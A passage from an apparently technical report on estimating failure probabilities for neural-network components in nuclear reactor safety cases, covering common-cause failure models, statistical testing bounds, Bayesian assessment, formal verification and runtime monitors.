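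In the 10 per cent case, the original estimate of 0.0001 is therefore wrong. The engineers who derived it may not have considered the unusual conditions in which the controller fails. Or the controller may itself impair the other layers, for example by flooding a shared data link or driving the plant into a state where the protection system's sensors read incorrectly. The limit at *p* = 1 holds only if the controller cannot make the other layers less reliable. An applicant should put more effort into showing that it cannot, with separate sensors and one-way data links, than into refining *p*.

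#### The beta-factor model

For redundant copies of the same equipment, analysts often use a *beta-factor model*. It splits each copy's failure probability *Q* into a part that affects one copy, (1 − β)*Q*, and a part that disables all of them together, β*Q*. The probability that two copies both fail is then

((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*.

With *Q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 for independent copies. Adding more copies barely helps. Suppose any two of four channels can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if at least three channels fail. If the channels were independent, the probability of failure would be about 4 × 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.1 it is still about 0.001, because adding channels does not reduce the shared part.

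Analysts estimate β for pumps and valves from failure records. They don't need such records to see that β is close to 1 for network errors when four copies of a fixed network receive the same readings, because all four copies will make the same error. The computers running the copies can still fail one at a time, so the analyst should model hardware failures and network errors separately, each with its own β.

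#### Where the dependence comes from

Redundant digital channels often have a lot in common even without machine learning. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software. Liu and colleagues cite a Brookhaven National Laboratory search of event reports from 2005 to 2015, which found 97 digital failures, 18 of them potential or confirmed common-cause failures. That share, nearly a fifth, suggests that common-cause failures are not rare, but it is not an estimate of β because plants report only the more serious events.

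Learned components add some less visible connections, such as shared training data. Two networks trained on the same data have the same gaps, and giving them different architectures may not help much. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) assumes in its method for machine learning that a network's function comes mainly from its training data and hardly at all from its architecture. On that assumption, two networks with different architectures but the same training data are much closer to two copies of one network than to two independent systems.

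A shared simulator can even cause a network and conventional equipment to fail together. Engineers may use the same simulator to train the network on accidents, set the limits at which the conventional protection acts, and check that passive cooling is adequate. If the simulator underestimates how quickly the coolant heats up, all three layers may act too late or do too little. The layers share no code or wiring, so an analyst who looks only at the plant's drawings won't find their shared dependence on the simulator.

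Liu and colleagues recommend treating two kinds of dependence differently. In an *internal* common-cause failure, redundant digital channels fail together in the same function, which a term like β*Q* can represent. In an *external* one, a single digital failure affects several plant systems or operator actions, as when the temperature estimate is wrong and both a pump and an alarm rely on it. They say analysts should usually model external failures explicitly in the event and fault trees. This seems especially important for learned components, since much of a large model's appeal is that it can combine many readings and serve many functions.

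### Why "failure rate" is an awkward idea

Two pumps of the same model may behave differently under the same conditions because one has a worn bearing or dirt in its motor. A failure rate summarizes many such small differences. A network with fixed weights has no such variation, so if it is wrong at a certain combination of temperatures and flows, it is wrong there every time. An operator can try again to start a pump that did not start, but running the network again under the same conditions will not correct its error.

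The chance in *p* comes from the plant instead. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an accident presents the network with input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the network fails on that input and 0 if it does not. Then

*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

the total probability of all the inputs on which it fails. The function *f* belongs to the network. The probabilities *P* belong to the operational profile, meaning the range and frequency of conditions that the network meets in use.

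Suppose the network fails whenever the pumps stop at low power, and at no other time. If 1 per cent of pump failures happen at low power, the network's failure probability, *p*, is 0.01. If the plant starts following demand on the grid and that share rises to 5 per cent, *p* becomes 0.05, although the network is the same. A company that copies a failure probability from one plant's PRA to another's is assuming that both plants have the same operating profile, which is a much bigger assumption for a network than for a pump.

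Bye accepts that, for this reason, machine-learning algorithms can to some extent be treated as deterministic software, but puts large language models in a different category because they can hallucinate. Bye notes that an AI engineer may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

Software can be assigned a failure probability, although some engineers conclude that it has none. An analyst can reasonably be uncertain about which accident will happen and about where the network's errors lie, and a probability can express both uncertainties. The first uncertainty would average out over many accidents, but the network's errors are fixed and affect every plant that uses it. The extent to which testing can reduce uncertainty about those errors is a separate problem.

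### How analysts put numbers on software

Analysts had trouble modelling software in PRAs long before neural networks were proposed for them. Liu and colleagues summarize three studies done for the NRC from 2007 to 2009. One found that conventional fault trees deal poorly with software reliability, digital common-cause failures and interdependent components, and recommended using expert judgement where data are sparse. Another modelled a digital feedwater controller as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. The model captured some of the controller's behaviour, but it grew very large, and there was too little data on software failures to estimate those probabilities. A third examined dynamic methods, which follow an accident through time. These can matter when the result depends on the order and timing of events, as it would with a controller that reacts continuously to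 the plant.

Idaho National Laboratory has since developed a family of methods that begin with hazards. The laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) describes one of them, RESHA. Analysts using these methods list the commands a system can give and ask how each could be unsafe: the system might not give it, give it when it should not, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time. They look particularly for software faults that redundant channels share. Analysts can ask these questions without knowing the code, so the methods cover wrong actions and work as well for a network as for conventional software.

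A hazard analysis produces a list of hazards without probabilities. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a platform in which analysts follow the hazard analysis with a reliability analysis and then calculate the consequences for the plant. One of the laboratory's tools for the reliability step is BAHAMAS, a program that Shorthill and colleagues explain in detail. The user divides the software's development into six stages, from concept to installation and maintenance, and lists the tasks in each. For each task, the user enters the type of human error that could occur, the number of reviews, and the share of relevant conditions that the reviewers covered. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these inputs into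 a probability for each type of software failure.

This method gets around the lack of failure records by inferring the software's quality from how people wrote and checked it. It fits a learned component badly, because a network may go wrong in part of its range even when everybody did every task correctly. Training can find a function that fits the data but is wrong between the data points, which leaves the analyst no human error to count. An analyst could add data collection and labelling to the list of human tasks, but that would not account for such failures.

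The alternative is to estimate reliability from operating records. Liu and colleagues conclude that these records are not yet good enough for routine estimates, even for conventional digital equipment. They found 43 digital failures, 20 of them related to software, in 1,580 event reports that plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023. A broader industry database contained 636 likely digital failures since 1997. But neither source consistently records how many devices were in service, how long they ran, or how often the plant called on them, so an analyst cannot calculate a failure rate. The cause was also unknown in 61 per cent of the software-related failures in the industry database.

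The method for calculating failure probability in a PRA is unsettled even for ordinary software, and as of December 2026 the NRC does not appear to have accepted any method for learned components.

### A first attempt for machine learning

The same 2024 report by Shorthill and colleagues contains one of the few attempts to extend this work to machine learning. Their method, DARE, compares each new input and the network's prediction with the training data. If *Q* is the network's accuracy in training and *μ* is the average similarity to a few nearby training examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated chance that the prediction is right is

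*r* = *Q* × *μ*.

If *r* falls below a threshold, the control system ignores the network and uses something else.

One test of the filter used a network that estimates the highest temperature inside the fuel in a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II as its coolant flow drops. The network made 510,000 predictions across 255 new accidents resembling those in its training data. The filter accepted about 384,000 predictions, all within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. It rejected about 80,000 wrong predictions and 46,000 right ones. On hotter accidents, it still accepted no wrong predictions, but it rejected about two-thirds of all predictions, and most of those it rejected were right.

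Such a filter helps a PRA mainly by turning a confident wrong answer into a refusal, which can start a conventional backup. The analyst can then model two basic events, "network unavailable" and "filter accepts a wrong answer". An unavailable network may be fairly common and do no harm, but accepting a wrong answer is dangerous. The filter accepted no wrong answers in these tests, which is encouraging, but that result depends on the similarity settings. When Shorthill and colleagues chose the settings that performed best on the training data, about 500 wrong predictions got through on the new accidents.

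The value of *r* should not go into a fault tree, because it depends on how far from a training example the user decides to trust the network, and a real failure probability would not depend on that choice. In one simulated accident, the filter rejected 31.5 per cent of correct predictions at one setting and 9.8 per cent at a more generous one, for the same network. The report itself says that the formula may be incomplete, and that a standard reliability equation based on *r* gave erratic results and implied that software wears out with use.

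Defining a demand is also a problem. In a PRA, a protection system usually faces one demand per accident, but the network made 2,000 predictions per accident, and about 84 per cent of its unfiltered predictions were right. If the wrong 16 per cent were scattered evenly, a controller could smooth them out and might never fail, but if they all fell in the most dangerous minute of every accident, it might fail every time. In the accident that Shorthill and colleagues plot in detail, the wrong predictions fell mostly between 25 and 75 seconds after the start. Accuracy per prediction, which machine-learning developers normally report, is therefore a poor guide to the *p* in an event tree, because the analyst needs to know how many accidents the controller would mishandle.

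### Leaving the number out

An applicant who finds *p* too hard to estimate may prefer one of the other systematic risk evaluations (SREs) that Part 53 allows, many of which need no failure probabilities. But the original argument for alternatives to PRA was about plants that can do little harm, not equipment whose failure probability nobody knows how to estimate. According to the NRC's *Alternative Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Approaches to Advanced Reactor Regulation* (2024), staff developed an earlier alternative after hearing that some designs, particularly very small reactors, might not need a PRA.

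Leaving the number out does have advantages. If an analyst enters *p* = 0.001 into a PRA because it seems reasonable, readers cannot tell the result from one based on 10,000 recorded pump starts. A team doing a hazard study has no such number to rely on, so it has to discuss what the network could command and what would stop it. The team is also more likely to find wrong actions that an analyst misses by treating the controller as something that either works or does not.

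How much the lack of probabilities matters depends on what the applicant has to do with the results. Besides choosing events and classifying equipment, the applicant must use the evaluation to help set controls on plant operations, and must have a way to identify the event sequences that matter most, according to eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*. An analyst can do all of this with judgement, but can't calculate Fussell-Vesely importance or risk achievement worth without probabilities. The applicant and the NRC may then disagree about whether the controller is significant, with no calculation to settle it. Similarly, a hazard study can show that two layers share a simulator, but not whether this matters a little or makes a release a thousand times more likely.

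A number is also easier to prove wrong. The same section requires the company to update its analysis at least every five years, including to reflect data on the plant's performance. If the company assumed in its PRA that the controller fails once in 100 demands and it has failed three times in 20, the assumption was almost certainly wrong. The same failures would be harder to interpret if its SRE had described the controller as "adequately reliable".

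Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI in general in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They say risk modeling needs scenarios to give a complete picture of the risk and estimates of likelihood to support real trade-offs. They also found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power, combine probabilistic assessment with deterministic guarantees.

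The NRC seems cautious about SREs as a full substitute for a PRA. It told commenters that SREs could be a supplement or "possibly an alternative" to a PRA covering all hazards, and that they were still under development. It has since published draft guidance on how its staff should review risk assessments, *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026). *Risk at the Center* (Lawrence, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory presentation, describes SREs as useful when a PRA is not practical and calls PRA the most mature method available.

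Most plants with a learned component would probably do best to combine a PRA with a hazard study. The PRA would cover the pumps, valves and conventional electronics, for which the company has data, and would assume that the controller always fails when needed. The hazard study would identify wrong actions the controller could take and its connections to other layers. The NRC has said that existing PRA standards let an applicant deal with some contributors to risk outside the PRA model. This approach differs from the purely worst-case analysis that the NRC rejected, because the worst-case assumption covers only the controller and the rest of the PRA still shows which sequences matter.

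If the controller is an extra layer, this approach works without an estimate of *p*, but the applicant has to show that the controller cannot disable the other layers and that its wrong actions are rare or harmless. If the controller replaces the protection system, the same assumption gives a release frequency of once in 10,000 years. The applicant still needs no estimate of *p* if the dose from that release is small enough. Otherwise the safety case depends on the controller working, and the applicant has to show how often it does, whether or not the analysis is called a PRA.

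## Can testing justify a failure probability for a learned component?

Testing can support a failure probability of one in 1,000 for a learned component, and perhaps one in 10,000, if the tests closely resemble the conditions the component will face in the plant. For lower probabilities, more tests add little, because doubts about the tests themselves outweigh the evidence from another test without a failure.

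Suppose a company is building the first reactor of a new design, and a fixed neural network will decide when to shut it down. The design has no operating history, so the company has to test the network on simulated accidents. Let *p* be the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen accident.

### How many tests?

The chance that the network passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A network with a high *p* would probably fail at least once, so a clean record is evidence against high values. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

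(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The table below applies this to the invented plant. It assumes that a real plant would need the network once in ten years, and that the company has 100 processors, each simulating one accident in ten minutes. The last two columns apply if the network has no failures.

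| Upper bound on *p* | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Wait for real accidents | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30,000 years | 5 hours |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 300,000 years | 2 days |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 3 million years | 3 weeks |

Operating experience can never provide this evidence for one plant, but a simulator can provide the required number of runs quite cheaply.

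### The 1993 results

Two papers from 1993 are the standard statements of how little testing can show about very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and an assessor who began with no opinion about its failure rate. They calculated the chance that it runs for another *t* hours as

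*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Civil aircraft must typically have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. An even chance of reaching 10⁹ hours without failure requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

Other evidence, such as a company's track record, gives only limited support. If a company's development method has produced five successful products out of five, and we start with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 6/7 chance, or 86 per cent, that the sixth will succeed. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

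In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, based on how long testing would take. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

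Butler and Finelli's arithmetic has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so an hour of safe flight requires 36,000 correct responses. A system that receives one input a month needs far fewer, and they calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough if each test takes a tenth of a second. They gave this little weight because such systems usually take longer to test, and because somebody has to judge whether each answer is right. But the exception matters for reactors, since a plant may need its shutdown system only once in several years.

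Nuclear requirements can also be much less strict than those for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines of the time under which nobody could assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software in a nuclear plant. The invented company could test to that level in two days. Some British requirements were far stricter. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 look back at their paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, the protection system at the Sizewell B plant needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ at around the same time, and the one later proposed for the UK EPR, a newer design, needed 10⁻⁹. By the 3/*n* rule, testing to those levels would take 30 million and 3 billion clean tests.

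In 2011 they accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought the remaining doubt had moved to the test equipment and the procedure for judging results. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit, though others often say they did. What a company can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence it needs.

Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect object to putting a probability on design faults, and regard the demand for such numbers as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that any claim about reliability involves doubt, and that probability is the natural way to express it. This seems right as long as the calculation also includes the doubts about the tests.

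Standards and regulators call for a mixture of testing and other evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate with it. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), nuclear regulators and technical bodies from nine countries say that an assessment needs evidence about how the developers worked and how competent they were, as well as tests of the finished code. They say their common positions still apply to machine learning. The NRC regularly attends the group's meetings but does not endorse the document for regulatory use.

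### Do the tests match the plant?

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the testers draw accidents at random from the network's operational profile, the mix of conditions it will meet in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognizes 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent if those numbers are swapped. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but with the actual proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

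Suppose the shutdown network fails in one out of 50 accidents that begin at low power and never fails otherwise. The company expects 1 per cent of accidents to begin at low power, so 30 of its 3,000 tests do. The chance that the network passes all 30 is 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent. If it passes, the company reports an upper bound of 0.001, which is correct because the true *p* is 0.0002. If the plant then starts to follow demand on the grid and 20 per cent of accidents begin at low power, the true *p* rises to 0.004, four times the reported bound. Machine-learning researchers call such a change in conditions *distribution shift*.

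For a first-of-a-kind reactor, nobody has observed the real mix of accidents. The company has to base the mix it tests on the accident frequencies estimated in its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so any accident the analysts overlooked goes untested.

The company can protect itself against errors in the mix by testing each kind of accident separately. If the network passes 3,000 tests at low power and another 3,000 at full power, the company has a bound of 0.001 for each, so *p* is below 0.001 for any mixture of the two. (The confidence that both bounds hold is about 90 per cent rather than 95.) *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) takes a similar approach for groups of language models, in which the assessor estimates a failure probability for each kind of demand, then combines the estimates while allowing for uncertainty about how common each kind is. However, ten kinds of accident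 need ten times as many tests as one, and any accident outside those ten remains untested.

#### Accuracy is a different quantity

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that a network's accuracy on a test set estimates its reliability only if the test set statistically represents actual use. It often doesn't, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the network performs well on every category, including rare ones. A balanced set might contain as many accidents at low power as at full power, regardless of how often each occurs at the plant.

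Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. To find faults, a tester rightly picks hard and suspicious cases, but the share of those cases that fail is weak evidence of how often the system will fail in use. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. A hundred such faults add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years adds 0.2.

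A company can use hard tests to estimate reliability if it corrects for having chosen them. In *importance sampling*, the tester might start half the test accidents at low power, then give each low-power failure less weight to reflect how rare such accidents are. In the invented plant, this would almost certainly expose the fault that 3,000 ordinary tests would miss more than half the time. The estimate still depends on the assumed profile, because the weights come from it.

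### Are the tests independent?

In Shorthill and colleagues' work on estimating fuel temperature, a network made 510,000 predictions across 255 simulated accidents. The predictions within one accident depend heavily on each other, so the rule should be applied to the number of accidents. If every prediction had been right, the bound would be 3/255, or about 0.012. Counting predictions instead would give 3/510,000, or about 0.000006, which is too low by a factor of 2,000.

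A company can make the same mistake with its test accidents. If it produces 30,000 runs by slightly varying 50 basic accidents, the network may pass or fail all the variations of a basic accident together. In the worst case, the runs count as only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.06.

This assumption is the easiest to satisfy in a simulator. Before each run, the tester draws an accident from the whole profile and resets the network and the simulated plant to a clean state. A network that retains information from earlier readings needs more care, because a realistic test has to include the hours before the accident.

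### Is the simulator right?

Suppose the simulator misrepresents one accident in 500, for example because it underestimates how quickly the coolant boils in a narrow channel, and the network would fail in all of those accidents. The network's real *p* is then at least 0.002. The company can run 30,000 or 30 million simulations without seeing one of these failures, because they do not happen in the simulator. The simulator's errors therefore limit how low a *p* the company can justify, however many simulations it runs.

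The problem is worse if the company trained the network on the same simulator, because the network may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Testing on a separately developed simulator would help, although two simulators of a new reactor often share experimental data.

Engineers can compare a simulator of an established design with decades of plant records, including some real accidents, but for a new design they have only laboratory experiments and perhaps a prototype. These can show that the simulator predicts pressures and temperatures well under the conditions tested, but nobody will create the worst accidents to test it. This is probably the largest weakness in any claim of a one-in-10,000 failure probability for a network in a first-of-a-kind reactor. To make that claim, the company needs good reason to believe that the simulator's errors would make the network fail in fewer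 than one accident in 10,000, and no number of simulated runs can show that.

### Who decides that the network passed?

Software engineers call the procedure for judging an outcome an *oracle*. For a shutdown system, it can be as simple as counting the network as having failed if the simulated fuel exceeded its temperature limit. To check whether a shutdown was unnecessary, the tester can rerun the same accident without the shutdown.

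Errors in judging test results weaken the bound. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, *n* tests with no recorded failures give a bound of 6/*n* rather than 3/*n*, and the company can compensate by doubling the number of tests. But if the oracle always misses one type of failure, such as damage from cooling the vessel too quickly, the tests give no bound for that type.

A network's diagnoses are harder to judge than its control actions. If a network predicts that a bearing will fail within a month and staff replace it, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Engineers may also disagree about which of several faults caused an alarm, and the company then measures the network against one engineer's opinion.

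### Is it still the same network?

A test result applies only to the version of the network that was tested. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines and change them. Wiesbrock notes that this is impossible with a deep network because nobody knows what its individual parameters mean. The company has to retrain the network, which may change its behaviour everywhere. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in conventional software a bad fix can do "unbounded" harm, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run without failures.

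Repeating the test until a network passes is also misleading. A network with a *p* of exactly 0.001 has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a company trains 20 such networks and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The company could then present only the network that passed. It should report every attempt, or keep a final set of accidents that it uses only once. Retraining after the plant is licensed is a separate problem.

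### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/*n* rule does not account for what the company knew before testing. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge through a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of *p*, which an assessor updates as results arrive. Two assessors with different priors can draw quite different conclusions from the same tests, and few people can honestly state a probability for every value of *p*.

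Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by requiring only a few beliefs from the assessor and using the most pessimistic result across every prior that fits them. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the aim is to prevent dangerously optimistic claims.

For example, suppose an assessor is 75 per cent confident, before any tests, that *p* is no more than 0.00001, and the plant needs *p* to be below 0.0001. The most pessimistic prior puts 75 per cent on exactly 0.00001. It puts the other 25 per cent on 0.0001, because a network that only just misses the target is the hardest bad network to expose. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence is

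0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

With good prior evidence, confidence in this case reaches 95 per cent after about 20,500 tests, about a third fewer than the 30,000 needed under the 3/*n* rule. An assessor with only moderate evidence, who begins with 50 per cent confidence, needs about 33,000, which is more than the rule requires.

The method can also require much more evidence than ordinary Bayesian inference. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many tests without a failure would justify a 99 per cent chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. If the assessor treats all values of *p* as equally likely, 4,602 tests are enough. If the assessor keeps only what that prior implies about three ranges of *p*, and assumes the worst within each range, about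 47,000 are needed. If the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure reduces the chance that the method can guarantee to zero, however many tests succeed.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, applied the method to an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. With the same 75 per cent starting belief, a growing record of passed tests first raises the assessor's confidence and eventually lowers it, because after an enormous number of passes the assessor begins to suspect that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures.

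If a reactor protection system is simple enough to be free of faults, the assessor's confidence can level off instead of falling. For example, if the assessor has a 70 per cent belief that the system is perfect and a 10 per cent belief that the tests are positively correlated, confidence levels off at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 per cent. Salako and Zhao do not extend this result to driving software that relies on machine learning, because nobody can expect such software to be faultless. Nobody can expect that of a shutdown network of any complexity either.

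The method guarantees that nobody who shares the assessor's stated beliefs and model of failures can justify less confidence, but those beliefs may still be wrong. For conventional protection software, an assessor might base the 75 per cent on short, well-reviewed code and a long record of similar products. It is hard to say what an assessor could base such a number on for the first network on the first reactor of its kind.

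### Dividing up the input space

Another reply to the 1993 papers is to look inside the range of possible inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide that range into small cells. For each cell *i*, they estimate the probability Op*ᵢ* that an input falls in it, and the probability λ*ᵢ* that the network misclassifies an input there. The overall probability of misclassification is

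λ = Σ Op*ᵢ* λ*ᵢ*.

In their simplest example, each input is a pair of numbers, such as a point on a map, and they use 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They test the network at random points in each cell. If a cell contains training points with different correct answers, they assume the network is always wrong there. Testing random points makes good use of computing power because the tester can examine the area around every recorded point, whereas an ordinary test uses only the point itself.

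The result is an estimate of λ with an upper confidence bound. It assumes that the data match the operational profile, that every input in a cell has the same correct answer, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. In cells with no data, Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as correct. This is a weak point for a reactor because the dangerous conditions are the ones without data.

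It fits reactors poorly in two ways. First, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements. For a network that reads 40 instruments, dividing each instrument's range into ten intervals gives 10⁴⁰ cells. Dong and colleagues reduce the number to evaluate by compressing the inputs into a few features and sampling some of the cells, but the compression can discard an unusual combination of readings that matters.

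The method also relies on a gap between classes. Photographs of cats are far enough from photographs of dogs that a small cell contains only one kind. A reactor's temperature rises continuously from values where the right answer is "keep running" to values where it is "shut down", so there is no gap. A designer could create one by defining a band of temperatures in which either answer is acceptable, but this would reduce the plant's operating margin.

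### Proofs, prediction ranges and unfamiliar inputs

Formal verification can prove that a network's output is acceptable for every input in a region. For example, a solver can search for a combination of readings where the coolant is above a certain temperature but the network does not send a shutdown signal. If a complete search finds none, the network sends the signal for every combination of readings with the coolant above that temperature. This proof doesn't require a random sample, independent test cases or an operational profile, so it avoids most of the problems of testing.

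Verification works best for small networks, because the search requires much more computation as the number of neurons and inputs grows. Dong and colleagues note that these methods give only a yes-or-no answer. If a single bad input exists, the proof fails, and the assessor learns nothing about how often that input would occur. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. The proof about coolant temperature assumes that the thermometer is right and that shutting down at that temperature is soon enough. Proving that the reactor stays safe, rather than that the network sends a signal, requires a model of the reactor's physics, which raises the same doubts as the simulator.

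**Conformal prediction** puts a range around each of a network's predictions. Suppose a network predicts the peak fuel temperature in an accident. Engineers test it on *n* accidents that they did not use in training, record how far off each prediction was, and use the largest error as a margin. If the next accident comes from the same source as those *n*, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 errors. The chance that it exceeds the margin is therefore at most 1/(*n* + 1).

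This holds for any network, however badly trained, though a bad one will produce a range too wide to be useful. To get the chance down to one in 10,000, the engineers need 9,999 simulated accidents. That is a third of what the 3/*n* rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker. The one in 10,000 is an average over all the sets of accidents they might have drawn, not a bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence for the set they have. It is also an average over kinds of accident, so the misses could all occur at low power, where the range might fail quite often. And if the simulator is wrong, real accidents do not come from the same source as the simulated ones.

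**Out-of-distribution detection**, such as the filter Shorthill and colleagues tested, flags inputs that look unlike the training data. Engineers can set a detector's false-alarm rate for familiar conditions, but they cannot give a general bound on how often it will miss unfamiliar ones, because that depends on what those conditions look like. If a flow sensor sticks at its usual value, for example, the readings may closely resemble those of a healthy plant. A detector is still worth having, especially in a new reactor, but a company cannot use it to derive a failure probability without assuming which unfamiliar conditions the plant will encounter.

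### Letting a simple monitor overrule the network

A designer can avoid most of this work by arranging the plant so that its safety does not depend on the network. This is called *runtime assurance*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version for cars with a "doer", a "checker" and a "fallback". In a reactor, the learned controller proposes a rod movement, and a monitor compares the proposal and the plant's condition with fixed limits. If either is outside the limits, the monitor shuts the reactor down or hands control to a conventional system. Littlewood and Strigini recommended separate, simple safety functions of this kind in 1993, partly because they are easier to assess.

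The company then has to justify its claims that the monitor detects danger in time, that the fallback works from any state the network has left the plant in, and that the network cannot block the monitor or the fallback. A monitor that compares a few readings with fixed limits may be simple enough to prove correct.

The network's reliability still matters. If it gives a dangerous command once a year and the monitor misses one in 10,000, the plant has an uncontrolled event once in 10,000 years, but at 100 dangerous commands a year, this rises to once in 100 years. The company therefore needs at least a rough upper limit on how often the monitor will have to act. Operating data can provide this quickly, because the company will notice a controller that triggers the monitor every few days.

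Bad sensors are the most direct threat. If the controller and the monitor share a thermometer that reads 30 °C too low, the controller overheats the reactor and the monitor doesn't detect it. Separate sensors, with several monitoring channels that vote, deal with most single faults. They help less when no instrument directly measures the quantity that matters, such as the temperature inside the fuel. The designer then has to set a cautious limit on something measurable.

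To prevent **late intervention**, designers can calculate the temperature at which the monitor must act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fuel must stay below 700 °C, that the network's worst possible command raises the fuel temperature by 5 °C a second, and that a shutdown takes eight seconds to stop the rise. The temperature can then climb 40 °C after the monitor acts. If the measurement can also be wrong by 10 °C, the monitor has to act at 650 °C. In a plant that normally runs at up to 630 °C, this leaves 20 °C between the top of the normal range and the point at which the monitor overrides the network.

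If the network could move the rods fast enough to cause a rise of 10 °C a second, the monitor would have to act at 610 °C, below the normal operating temperature, so the plant could not run. A mechanical limit on rod speed solves this. The calculation uses the worst command the hardware allows, so the company needs a good model of the physics but does not need a failure probability for the network.

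A cautious monitor causes some **needless shutdowns**. If it checks the plant once a second, it makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in 10 million raises a false alarm, the plant shuts down needlessly about three times a year. Each shutdown loses money and carries a small risk because the plant must remove decay heat. Staff may also feel pressure to loosen the monitor's limits.

It is hard to tell from operating records whether an intervention was needless. As Salako and Muhammad explain, the intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not show that it was unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad also found that if records only count "failures", without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously may end up dangerously optimistic.

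This design suits a power controller well, because a reactor has a fairly clear safe state and a few measurements show when it is leaving the normal range. It is much less suited to a network that replaces difficult human judgement. If a network is used to work out from conflicting readings which of two cooling routes is intact, a simple monitor cannot check the answer, and a monitor that could would make the network unnecessary. Runtime assurance is therefore more useful for learned components that improve performance than for those that do a task only a learned component could do.

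### Deliberate attack

The probabilities so far are based on the assumption that accidents occur without regard to the network's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. Suppose a network fails on only one in a million of its normal inputs. If an attacker finds an input that causes failure and can feed it to the network, the probability of failure is 1. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon, and notes that related research suggests such counterexamples can always be found.

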